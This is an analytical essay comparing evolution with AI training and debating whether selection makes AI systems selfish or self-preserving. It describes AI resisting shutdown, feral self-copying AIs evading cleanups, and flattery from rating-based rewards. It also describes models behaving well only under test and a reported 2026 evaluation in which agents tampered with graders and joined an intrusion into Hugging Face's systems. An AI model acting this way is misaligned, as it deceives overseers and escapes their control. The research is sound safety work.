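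Differences between models can be more informative than similarities. If ten models learn from nearly the same text and only the four trained with a certain reward resist shutdown, the reward is the most likely cause.

### Agents that learn without human text

Agents that were never trained on text offer a cleaner comparison. Marks and colleagues point to networks that started with random weights and learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level only by playing against themselves. Whatever aims such a network develops therefore can't come from human characters.

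Researchers could test whether deception comes from human text by using a simulated world where agents compete for energy, send each other messages and sometimes face a switch that ends their run. They would train one agent from random weights and give a language model the same tasks and rewards. If both learned to mislead their rivals, human text would not be necessary for deception. If only the language model did, text would be the likely source, provided the other agent was capable enough to deceive and stood to gain by it.

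The world would need careful design, because people can build the answer into it. A chess program protects its king only because losing the king loses the game under the rules. It also can't lie about where its pieces are, because both players see the board. A language model trained on filtered text can't substitute for an agent that has read nothing. The filter that Tice and colleagues used removed most of what people had written about AI but left in what people had written about themselves.

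## What natural selection and gradient descent share, and how they differ

The argument from shared selection needs evolution and AI training to be alike in some way that affects which traits they produce. They are certainly alike in their mathematics. In the 1970s the biologist Russell Lande published an equation for how selection shifts the average of a trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

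- z̄ is the population's average for the trait, and Δz̄ is the change in that average over one generation.
- G is the heritable variance, which measures how much individuals differ in the trait, counting only the differences that offspring inherit.
- W̄ is mean fitness, the average number of surviving offspring per individual, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- ∇ stands for the gradient, or slope. Here it means how fast ln W̄ rises as the average trait increases.

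The update in gradient descent looks much the same:

Δw = −η ∇L

Here w is the network's weights, η is the step size and L is the loss. The minus sign appears because training lowers the loss, whereas selection raises fitness. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent".

Suppose the variance in the finches' beak depth is 1 square millimeter, 90% of it is heritable (so G = 0.9), and ln W̄ rises by 0.5 for each extra millimeter of average depth. The next generation's beaks will then be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 millimeters deeper on average, the same figure that R = h²S gave. A step of gradient descent is also a product. In the one-weight model, a step size of 0.1 times a slope of 4 moved the weight by 0.4, from 5 to 4.6.

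G and η occupy the same place in the two equations, but engineers choose η, while G depends on the population and can fall to zero. If every finch had inherited the same beak depth, G would be zero, and the drought would have killed birds without changing the beaks of the next generation. Gradient descent doesn't need a population of differing networks, because the computer calculates the slope from a single network. Reinforcement learning does need variation, because the model's attempts have to differ before training can favor some over others.

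When selection acts on several traits, G becomes a table of numbers (a matrix) that also records which traits offspring tend to inherit together. If the entry linking beak depth to beak width were 0.5, the same drought would widen beaks by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 millimeters as a by-product, even if width made no difference to survival. By-products arise for a different reason in networks, where many behaviors depend on the same weights. A training step that improves a model's code can also change how it talks.

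### What the Price equation adds

Lande's equation is about heritable traits in living populations. The Price equation, which the theorist George Price published in 1970, is more general. In the notation of Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, it is:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

θ is the amount of the trait in each variant, and θ̄ is the average. This time w is relative fitness, the factor by which a variant's share of the population grows, which averages 1. The first term is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The second is the average change between a variant and its own copies, weighted by fitness. Biologists often describe the two terms as selection and transmission.

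The equation also applies to the file-copying agent. Suppose developers let the agent make sixteen attempts at a job, discard the failures and train it to imitate the successes. Four attempts save a copy, and two of those succeed. Two of the other twelve also succeed. Copying therefore occurs in 25% of all attempts but 50% of the successful ones, so the first term, the change due to selection, is 0.25. If imitation is imperfect, and one in ten of the new attempts modeled on a copy-saving success leaves out the copying, the second term is −0.05 and the rate of copying ends up at 45%.

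This calculation does not involve genes. Frank shows that if fitness is written as a straight-line function of the trait, the first term becomes variance times slope, as in Lande's equation. If the variants cluster very tightly around their average, the slope becomes an ordinary gradient, and the same expression describes changes to a single network. He generalizes this to Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. The force f is usually the slope of performance, and M rescales the step. In evolution, M is the population's covariance matrix, and in plain gradient descent it is a fixed number. The bias b covers other systematic changes, such as momentum, which keeps an optimizer moving in the direction it was already going. The term ξ is random noise.

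This law is a way of dividing up change, and Frank is explicit that it is "not an empirical hypothesis". It fits almost any learning method, including the Kalman filter, a standard technique for estimating quantities such as an aircraft's position from noisy readings. Nobody expects a Kalman filter to want to survive, so fitting the same formula as natural selection can't be enough to give a system an animal's motives. Grimmer similarly objects that the law classifies the parts of an algorithm without identifying the evolutionary mechanisms that could produce it.

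### Evolving a network's weights

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved something stronger. In one special case, mutation and selection amount to gradient descent. Their method trains a single network without calculating any slopes:

1. Add a small random number to every weight. The numbers follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ.
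2. Calculate the new loss, and keep the change if the loss has not risen.
3. If the loss has risen by ΔU, keep the change with probability e^(−βΔU). Otherwise restore the old weights.
4. Repeat.

The number β sets how strict the selection is, since a higher β means that fewer harmful mutations survive.

The one-weight model from the introduction to gradient descent shows why this works. Its loss is (w − 3)², so the slope at w = 5 is 4. Suppose each mutation moves the weight up or down by 0.01, and β is 2. A downward mutation lowers the loss, so it always survives. An upward mutation raises the loss by about 0.04, so it survives with probability e^(−0.08), or about 92%. Averaged over both directions, the weight moves down by about 0.0004 per mutation. This matches the proof, which shows that the average movement is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. Here the step size is 0.0001, and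 multiplying it by the slope of 4 gives 0.0004.

The rest of the movement is noise, and each mutation is 25 times as large as the average drift. If the slope stayed at 4, it would take about 600 mutations for the drift to move the weight as far as the noise typically does, whereas calculating the gradient gives the right direction on the first step.

The match is exact only as mutations shrink towards zero, although Whitelam and colleagues also observed it in simulations of shallow and deep networks with mutations of ordinary size. It does not extend to populations of networks that exchange information, or to mutations that rewire a network. Evolution involves populations, and some of its mutations are large. Grimmer also objects that the rule for keeping mutations comes from statistical physics, and calls the result "scientifically inert" for biologists.

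His own proof, which starts from population genetics, shows that ordinary gradient descent faithfully simulates an evolving population once the programmer adds a particular kind of random drift. The size of that drift depends on the mutation rate and on how the population's variance is changing. Adam, an optimizer that developers commonly use for language models, can simulate evolution in this way only after a change to its momentum term. But the proof covers asexual populations, and humans reproduce sexually, which breaks up combinations of genes that worked well together.

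Even without these limits, both results would describe only how weights change under a given loss or fitness function. They would not establish whether lying, hoarding or loyalty improves the score, which depends heavily on the differences between evolution and training.

### Genes and weights

Genes don't specify a brain connection by connection. The human genome has about three billion DNA bases, which *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* puts at around 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and training adjusts each one directly. At two bytes each, the weights take up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much as the genome.

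Yudkowsky and Soares think this bottleneck helps explain why some people care about honesty for its own sake. A few genes could not hold a complete guide to when lying is useful, and human ancestors had to look honest long before they were clever enough to work out which lies were safe. Genes that made people care about honesty were a compact solution. A network, by contrast, has room for a huge number of separate conversational habits, so it could be honest in one kind of conversation and not in another. This weakens the inference from human honesty and friendship to similar motives in AI. It also weakens some alarming inferences. If a general desire to stay alive is a compact genetic solution to many different dangers, a network under the same pressure might develop many narrow habits instead.

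Yudkowsky and Soares point out that, despite the bottleneck, natural selection can sometimes find deeper tricks than gradient descent, because it can change how genes build an organism, while gradient descent adjusts numbers within a fixed design.

A second difference is how much information each process takes in. An animal's survival or death depends on all its genes together and doesn't show which ones were responsible. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that selection could add only a handful of bits (answers to yes-or-no questions) to the human genome per generation. Gradient descent uses a separate slope for each of billions of weights on every batch of text. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a thousand batches can put far more information into a network than a thousand generations put into a genome. Crude human drives, such as a taste for anything sweet, are therefore weak evidence that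 AI motives will be equally crude.

Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection more closely than pretraining does. Like an organism, an agent that works for an hour and then passes or fails a test gets one result for a long series of actions. Reinforcement learning is also the stage at which a habit like saving a copy could increase reward.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks that comparing genomes with weights is a mistake to begin with. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he matches the parts differently:

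| What it does | In humans | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of brain cells | Activations, the numbers a network calculates as it runs |

On this view, gradient descent corresponds to human learning during a lifetime, and evolution is more like someone repeatedly rewriting the training code. Pope had already argued in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) that to understand how values form, people should look at human learning and the brain's reward circuits.

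In most animals, everything learned during a lifetime disappears at death. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope roughly estimates that if a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts twenty years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of evolution. Once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture could advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI training has no similar loss to recover, because the weights carry over from one batch to the next. Developers often train new models from scratch, but Pope notes that each leading model uses far more compute than the last, so reusing the earlier training would add comparatively little.

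Pope is arguing against the "sharp left turn", the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did, while the methods for controlling AI stop working. Because people's learning is lost when they die, the human leap is weaker evidence that AI will make a similar one. AI could still advance very quickly, and Pope mentions AI systems that do AI research as one way this might happen.

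### Surroundings and objectives

Human ancestors spent their lives among relatives, allies and rivals. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe friendship as a distant echo of the need for allies in a tribe, and romantic love as one of human mating patterns. A model that predicts text or repairs software has no kin and needs no mate, so selection gives no reason to expect it to form these attachments, though it may imitate them. They compare expecting such attachments to expecting a robot arm to contain blood because human arms do, when blood serves the needs of flesh and a robot arm can run on electricity.

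Developers could try to supply the missing pressures by training AIs in simulated tribes. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this would work, since they think that even evolution, restarted from something like a jellyfish, would almost certainly not produce human values again. Nobody can run that experiment, so their confidence rests on judgment. Some of the missing pressures are also easy to restore. For example, an agent that negotiates with the same partners thousands of times during training benefits from a good reputation, even if it never forms friendships.

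AI developers also choose which tasks to set in training and how to score them, and they can change the scoring when they dislike the results, whereas nobody decided that the drought on Daphne Major should favor deep beaks. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist argues that this makes a large difference. She says evolution left open how an animal should reproduce, so many strange drives could work, while language models have to match billions of examples that people chose, which leaves much less room for strange solutions. If she is right, unintended human desires don't show that unintended AI motives are unavoidable.

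Developers choose how outputs are scored, but that isn't the same as choosing what training produces. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers are more like natural selection than like engineers, because they favor certain outputs without knowing what machinery inside the network produces them. Their example is flattery. Developers wanted helpful models and rewarded answers that users liked, and users like praise. The training examples fit a motive to help people just as well as a motive to be rated helpful, but the selection target, meaning what the process rewarded, was the rating. Developers also have less control over which systems spread after release than over what they reward in training.

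### Simple solutions

Both processes may favor simple solutions. Suppose a network learns to add hours on a clock, so that 9 plus 5 makes 2, but sees only some of the possible sums during training. Countless rules fit those examples but give wrong answers to the rest, yet networks often find the rule that works for every sum. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* gives a common explanation: training is roughly like drawing at random from all the weight settings that fit the examples, and far more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones.

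Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has some bias toward simplicity, but think natural selection's is much stronger because the genome is so small. Pope disagrees, saying that if one network were trained by gradient descent and another by evolution, he would have no strong expectation about which would learn the simpler function. He adds that the genome's small size limits what evolution can put into the human learning process, which is different from limiting what a person can then learn.

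If Pope is right that natural selection and gradient descent both have a strong bias toward simplicity, that bias would make the same traits likely only if the same things were simple for both. An ape can predict its neighbor by using its own brain as a model, because the two brains work alike, but an untrained network has nothing human to reuse. After pretraining, however, the network can already produce human characters, and adapting one of those may be the simplest way to get a good score. That would make human traits more likely, but the reason would be that the network was trained on human text.

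### The quarrel over the human case

Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their case on human evolution. It selected for inclusive genetic fitness, but people ended up wanting food, sex, company and fun. Inclusive genetic fitness is roughly the number of copies of its genes an individual leaves, including through relatives.

Yudkowsky and Soares use squirrels to explain why natural selection produced urges instead of plans. A squirrel that stored nuts as part of a plan to have young in the spring would need to understand winter, starvation and mating. The ancestors of squirrels had to survive winter long before any of them had a brain capable of that, so an urge to bury nuts spread instead. The urge isn't a very good substitute for a plan, since squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of what they hide, apparently because they forget where it is. Similarly, beavers plug holes when they hear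 running water but ignore visible leaks that researchers have silenced. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to strengthen whatever mechanism most easily improves the score, leaving a capable AI with a mess of such urges and none of the motives its developers wanted.

The first of Pope's two answers is that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them want it. He compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by choosing only the shape of the fuselage before takeoff, without knowing where the airport is. A language model, by contrast, does have concepts of honesty, kindness and human welfare during training, because it has learned them from text.

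This is a strong objection to treating AI as a repeat of human evolution, but a model can understand a value without being motivated by it. A model that understands welfare presumably also understands approval, and rewards based on ratings could lead it to pursue either one. Developers can try to train a model to pursue a concept it understands, but the flattery example shows how training can produce a different motive.

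Pope's second answer is that people learn to like ice cream during their own lives. Evolution built reward circuits that respond to sugar and fat, and when a modern child eats ice cream, the circuits respond and the child learns to want more. People often describe this taste as a desire that evolution trained on berries and honey and that misfired in the modern world. Pope says the ancestral human and the modern child are two separate learners with separate training, so comparing them doesn't show how one trained AI will behave in a new situation. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, but admits that this isn't easy, since the reward often comes from a second network whose exact behavior nobody knows.

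The explanation fits ice cream better than it fits contraception. The women who bought the first birth-control pills in 1960 had formed their desires before the pill existed. They were the same learners with a new option, and they used it to have sex without getting pregnant. Pope could reply that nothing in their lives had rewarded having children as such, only the things that led to it. That reply seems right, but it also implies a risk for AI. If a reward always arrives together with the intended result during training, the system may form no attachment to the result.

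Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects to Pope's broader claim that people should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress altogether once they understand why human abilities took off and see that the cause doesn't apply to AI. Pope imagines a car company whose cars explode because its owners use landmines as hubcaps, and says other car makers have almost nothing to learn from it. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz asks what people would think if humans had consciously pursued genetic fitness and civilization had grown slowly over millions of years. He argues that everyone would count that as reassuring about AI, so what actually happened must count at least a little in the other direction.

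His logic is sound, but the evidence could be very weak. One hypothesis is that AI training usually produces the wrong motives, and another is that it usually produces the right ones. Under either hypothesis, people were very likely to end up not wanting fitness, because ancestral humans had no concept of it. If the chances were 99% under the first hypothesis and 95% under the second, someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should raise the probability of the first from 50% to about 51%. These figures are invented, but anyone who accepts Pope's point about concepts should choose figures that are close together.

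Other critics deny that humans diverged from what evolution selected them for. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues this, and concludes that if the analogy holds, AIs should be much more likely to do what training selected them for. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* compares evolution with dairy farming, where people say that farmers breed cows for milk, not for fitness. By the same standard, evolution selected humans to find food, mate, make allies and avoid disease, and people do want these things.

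This is partly an argument about words, because both sides agree on what humans want. It does lead to better advice for forecasters, which is to look at the particular behaviors that training rewarded, but those behaviors are easier to list in hindsight. In the dialogue, the optimist thinks aliens watching early humans could have predicted that civilized people would care about sex and sugar. The pessimist agrees and adds that such aliens could also predict what language models will come to care about, in terms that have no human translation.

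*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* makes a different defense, arguing that human intelligence enormously increased genetic fitness instead of driving the species extinct. Population figures support this so far, and they show that people's desires have served reproduction well. But a desire can serve an end without aiming at it, and the worry about AI is what happens when new options let a system satisfy its desires without serving that end.

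### Selective breeding as a comparison

Some critics of the evolution argument think selective breeding is a better comparison. A breeder decides which animals reproduce, controls where they live and can inspect each generation before choosing the next. AI developers do much the same with training tasks, scores and tests. The results of breeding are also more encouraging. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* points to loyal dogs, and expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and friendliness would remain roughly friendly even as they became smarter than humans.

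The pessimist answers with two breeding programs that went wrong. In one, people selected insects for small populations, and the insects began to eat larvae, though they could have become slower to breed instead. In the other, breeders chose the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop, and got aggressive hens that made their neighbors less productive.

To illustrate the second failure with invented figures, suppose a hen that bullies five neighbors lays 20 more eggs a year, while each neighbor lays 10 fewer. The coop loses 30 eggs, but the bully has the highest count, so the breeder keeps her chicks. The breeder wanted a productive coop but selected for laying more than the neighbors. A breeder who compared whole coops would have rejected the bully. Something similar happens when developers compare single answers by how much users like them and end up with a model that flatters, which nobody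 wanted.

Breeding is a poor guide to how much control AI developers have, because it can work only with existing variation and acts through the same small genome as natural selection. The optimist doubts that anyone could breed an animal to speak perfect English, but gradient descent can train a model to do so from random weights. A dog breeder also can't adjust one habit slightly in every puppy.

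In another respect, breeding makes the task look too easy. Breeders began with wolves, which live in packs and already formed attachments. A network with random weights has no attachments to start from. A pretrained model is closer to the wolf, because it can already play kind and loyal characters as well as cruel ones, and later training can favor some over others. Even so, success with dogs is limited evidence about a very capable AI. No dog has been clever enough to find options its breeder hadn't thought of, so nobody knows whether a dog that could would stay loyal.

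### From the form of the update to the traits

The form of the update determines little about which traits evolve. Lande's equation applies both to the drought of 1977, when the finches' beaks became deeper, and to the years after the rain of 1983, when they became shallower again. Only the slope of fitness changed, because the seeds had changed. So we can't conclude that AIs will have human traits just because gradient descent has the same form.

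The comparison still supports the weaker conclusion that optimization doesn't always create a desire for what it measures, because evolution produced creatures whose motives differ from what it selected for. This is a reason to test what a trained system wants instead of inferring its motives from its score. But we can't use the comparison to estimate how often a system's motives will differ from what the score measures, or to predict which motives will appear when they do.

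To predict a trait from selection, a forecaster needs evidence about whether more of that trait would improve the score in that system's training. For example, the same algorithm could strengthen the habit of saving a copy in an agent whose servers often restart, but remove it from an agent whose servers never fail and that loses a little reward for every unnecessary step.

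## Blind selection, breeding and market competition

Training adjusts the weights inside one network, but selection can also act on whole AI systems after training. Developers release some models and drop others, customers switch from one agent to another, and engineers build new systems from those that did well. If this works enough like natural selection, it could favor AIs that protect and spread themselves, even if training never rewarded this.

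### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argued in 2023 that it will. His case has roughly six steps:

1. Variation: there will be many AI systems, and they will differ, because an army, a company and a private user want different things from an agent.
2. Retention: new systems will resemble earlier ones. Developers modify old systems, imitate their rivals' products, and reuse designs and data even when they train a model from scratch.
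3. Differential success: people will adopt and copy some systems more than others.
4. These are Lewontin's conditions, so AI systems will evolve by natural selection.
5. Natural selection usually favors selfishness, and the circumstances that produce exceptions won't hold between AIs and people.
6. Competition between companies and between states will make this selection strong enough to overwhelm safety measures.

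He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, but they are also true of web browsers, one of Hendrycks's examples. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, and Microsoft built its successor on the same technology as Chrome. This competition has not made browsers resist deletion, so the argument depends mostly on steps 5 and 6.

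For step 5, Hendrycks goes through the mechanisms that make animals cooperate. Animals help their relatives, who share many of their genes, but people and AIs aren't related. Animals also help those who can return the favor. Hendrycks thinks this could work while people still have something to offer, but he expects far more capable AIs to gain as little from people as people do from ravens.

He also gives an example of how selfishness could spread. Suppose one AI is easy to deactivate, and another is so entangled in a company's daily operations that deactivating it would be very inconvenient. The company is more likely to get rid of the first, so the entangled kind lasts.

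This is plausible, but neither AI has to want anything. Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly enough to cover an AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless, even if the AI has no idea what a person is. Selection could fill the economy with AIs that are selfish in this sense without giving any of them a motive to survive. To predict that motive, he would also need to show that AIs that try to entrench themselves spread faster than those that are merely hard to replace.

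### Two senses of "natural selection"

Zador and LeCun's claim that AIs never went through natural selection is too strong if Lewontin's conditions are all that natural selection requires. *Instrumental succession* similarly contrasts the evolutionary history of humans with the engineered history of AIs. Boudry and Friederich defend a more careful version of Zador and LeCun's claim. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that it is the kind of selection that made animals selfish.

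They rely on a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, which treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. He places populations on several scales, such as how accurately offspring copy their parents, whether small changes have small effects on success, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because they multiply at different rates but their copies don't mutate.

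AI development is also far from the clearest cases. A finch inherits its genes from two parents, and those genes change mostly through small, accidental mutations. In animals and plants, these occur at most about once per ten billion DNA letters copied. An AI developer can borrow an idea from any competitor, combine parts of several older systems or replace a whole design at once. Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. Engineers have some idea what a change will do before they make it, and they decide which results to keep.

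Dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others, so dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks's argument changes the meaning of "natural selection" between steps 4 and 5. In step 4, the term covers everything that meets Lewontin's conditions, including dog breeding. In step 5, it has to mean blind selection, in which nobody chooses, because that is the kind that tends to produce selfishness. Dogs are a counterexample to step 5 if the term keeps its broad meaning throughout, and if it has the narrow meaning throughout, Lewontin's conditions are not enough to establish step 4.

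Hendrycks replies that people who choose between AIs are often not free to choose what they would like. When a company picks the most competitive agent because its rivals will do the same, market competition is driving the choice, and he sees little point in calling this artificial selection.

Boudry and Friederich answer that markets can favor safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and flying has become much safer. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses than a reactor and its workings are opaque even to its makers. But they point out that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genetics, despite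 occasional accidents such as poisonous potatoes.

The airline comparison works best for visible harms to customers. Passengers avoid an airline whose planes crash. But a company may gain when its agent misleads a regulator, and its customers may never find out.

The dog example leaves out breeding's failures, such as the aggressive hens produced by selecting for high egg counts. Boudry and Friederich do warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since an army could deliberately breed lethal AIs. The hens are a more serious problem for their argument, because a breeder with full control over reproduction can still favor a bad trait by accident.

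### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich consider a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed without human control have gone feral, and blind selection acts on them again.

AIs could go feral too, by copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. If this went on for many generations, with some variation between copies, Boudry and Friederich would expect the AIs to strive for dominance and aggressively resist being switched off. They therefore agree with Hendrycks about what blind selection would do, but disagree with him about whether market competition between companies is blind selection.

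They add that AIs free of human control might plan their own development instead of leaving it to chance. Feral AIs would also start out with whatever traits people had bred into them. One reader of Boudry's work commented that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. This is somewhat reassuring about the first few generations of feral AIs, but software can go through generations much faster than dogs.

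### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made the argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment and people gradually lose control. They expect cheating, parasitism and deception in ecosystems, even among very simple systems.

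They have some evidence for this from Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, grants that it produced parasites, and then parasites that lived off those parasites. Tierra's programs had read no human text and couldn't plan, so neither inheritance from text nor means-end reasoning can explain the result. This is a clean example of selection producing a familiar kind of behavior in software, but it provides little evidence about motives because Tierra's parasites don't have any.

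The claim about breeders matters more for current AI. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers selected for traits that didn't affect how well they could control the animals. For example, a cow that gives more milk is no harder to keep fenced in. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a model that is better at finding flaws in software may also be better at finding flaws in its own restrictions.

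Boudry replies that programmers have made chess computers stronger for decades without making them harder to control. Chess is a weak test, because skill at chess involves no knowledge of people, computer networks or off switches. His claim that greater ability doesn't bring a desire to dominate is more convincing. But Müller and colleagues can accept that claim and still be right about control. A developer can safely run a weak model with bad motives because it can't do much harm. As models become more capable, safety depends more on what they are inclined to do.

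Müller and colleagues think some current research is moving toward an ecosystem. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Boudry classes it as breeding because people chose the tests, which consist of fixing bugs and solving programming problems. He seems right, but a coding score, like an egg count, can reward traits that the people who chose it didn't intend.

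They also disagree about open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and share. Müller and colleagues think selection by so many users, hobbyists and competitors looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders produced the many kinds of dogs, and that such varied tastes make it less likely that all AIs will become selfish. That holds only if tastes vary. If nearly everyone keeps the assistant that is hardest to give up, thousands of breeders will select for the same trait.

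Both sides think that feral AIs would be hard to eliminate, because imperfect control favors whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Suppose one feral copy in 1,000 hides well, and each cleanup deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. If the survivors multiply after each cleanup, hidden copies make up about 5% of the population after the first cleanup and 71% after the second. Boudry still expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than the end of humanity.

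Boudry agreed in a letter to the journal that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but thought Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have exploited security flaws to do it, though they acknowledge that evolution didn't cause this. They also argue from the precautionary principle that regulators shouldn't wait for certainty when the possible harms include the collapse of society. This argument supports restricting self-copying AIs, which Boudry also favors, but it isn't evidence about how likely those AIs are to evolve.

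Self-copying is only one ingredient of an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking each deployment for five:

- the ability to create new instances of itself;
- prompts, memories, code or other features that persist from one version to the next;
- ways for those features to change;
- pressures that favor some versions over others;
- access to outside resources, such as web browsers or cloud computing.

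Checking whether a particular agent meets the conditions for natural selection is more useful than asking whether AI in general has escaped human-directed selection. Selection can't act on an agent that only makes identical copies of itself, because the copies don't vary. An agent that rewrites its own instructions, keeps the changes and can rent servers meets most of the conditions.

### When helping people pays

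Hendrycks expects selection to favor selfishness once people have little to offer. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to calculate how much people would need to offer. In the model, each family of AIs consists of many copies that share weights and infrastructure. Some copies use part of their resources to help people, and the other copies use all of theirs to multiply. Occasionally a failure hits the whole family at once, and people repair some of the damaged copies, favoring the helpful ones.

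Helping slows a family's growth in normal times, but acts as insurance against these failures. If people repair copies but give no other rewards, the share of helpful copies that selection favors is:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(a/h)/r

- p is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and deployment.
- c is the fraction of its resources that a helpful copy gives up.
- s is the accuracy with which people direct repairs to helpful copies, where 0.5 means they don't discriminate and 1 means they never make a mistake. The letter r stands for 2s − 1.
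- a is the AIs' capacity to repair themselves, and h is people's capacity to repair them.

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. If failures strike in 2% of cycles and helping costs 10% of a copy's resources, the formula gives these shares:

| People's accuracy | AIs' self-repair, relative to human repair | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
| 90% | None | 8% |
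| 85% | None | 0% |
| 100% | One tenth | 10% |
| 100% | One quarter | 0% |

An example with fifty cycles, one failure, perfect accuracy and no self-repair shows where the 20% comes from. A family with no helpful copies dies out at the failure because it gets no repairs. A family in which every copy helps survives the failure intact but grows 10% more slowly in the other 49 cycles. A family with 20% helpful copies loses most of its members in the failure but grows only 2% more slowly in the other cycles. It ends up about thirteen times as large as the family in which every copy helps.

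The model therefore contradicts the idea that selection must favor selfishness, but the helpfulness it predicts is fragile. If AIs can put resources into repairing themselves, and this protects them more than helping people does, selection abruptly switches to favoring self-repair. Even without self-repair, a growing AI population can spread human repair so thin that helping people to get it is no longer worthwhile. People may also stop distinguishing helpful AIs from unhelpful ones, because judging them takes effort and even people who don't do it benefit from helpful AIs. If people also give rewards in normal times, and helpful copies receive enough more than the others to outweigh the burden of helping, selection favors AIs that always help, but only while people keep telling helpful copies from the rest.

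Even if AIs become somewhat helpful, they may not be helpful enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AIs increase human population growth and that other AIs reduce it. In 52% of one set of 1,000 simulations, which differed only in when failures struck, AIs became helpful enough within ten human generations to sustain the human population. Of the two histories they describe in detail, people did better in the one with more early failures, because those failures slowed the growth of the AI population. In the model, AIs that can't repair themselves at all can't drive people to extinction, because their own numbers collapse as people become scarce.

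These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The insurance works because copies in the same family act independently, so some help while others multiply. If all of a family's copies made the same choice, selection would normally favor families that always help or families that never do. The model also leaves out motives, and a copy counts as "helpful" if it does something useful for people that slows its own growth. The model is mainly useful for identifying what to measure, such as how accurately people can tell helpful AIs from the rest.

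### What breeders can see

Boudry writes that when a model appears to deceive people, AI companies retrain it and select against such behavior in later releases, much as breeders would. A company might even shelve a finished model that did badly in alignment tests. This would count against the strongest version of Hendrycks's step 6, since the company would be giving up a release in a competitive market. But training would already have produced the unwanted behavior, and the company could reject the model only because its tests revealed the problem.

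Tests reveal common problems much better than rare ones. Müller and colleagues argue that breeders of complex AIs can judge only the "phenotype", meaning what the system visibly does, and will therefore miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a risky model fails catastrophically in one task out of 100,000, and a safer one in one out of a million. In a test of 10,000 tasks, the risky model has about a 90% chance of no catastrophic failures, and the safer one about 99%. The developer will usually see no difference and choose the more useful model. If that is the risky one and it handles ten million tasks a day, it will fail catastrophically about a hundred times a day.

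Breeders who see only behavior select for good behavior under test. Models that behave well everywhere pass, but so do models that behave well only when someone is checking, which is how breeding could favor deception. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI would need to be selfish before it had any selfishness to hide. That is a fair point about where the selfishness comes from, but a bad trait can arise as a by-product of training and survive because the tests don't detect it.

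Agents can also interfere with the tests. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A developer who chose which agents to copy by their grades alone would mistake successful tampering for excellent work. Harsher penalties don't necessarily help. In Lo and Zhao's model, penalties that are too weak leave selfish behavior profitable, but ones that are too strong can make evading control, or merely looking compliant, more profitable than complying.

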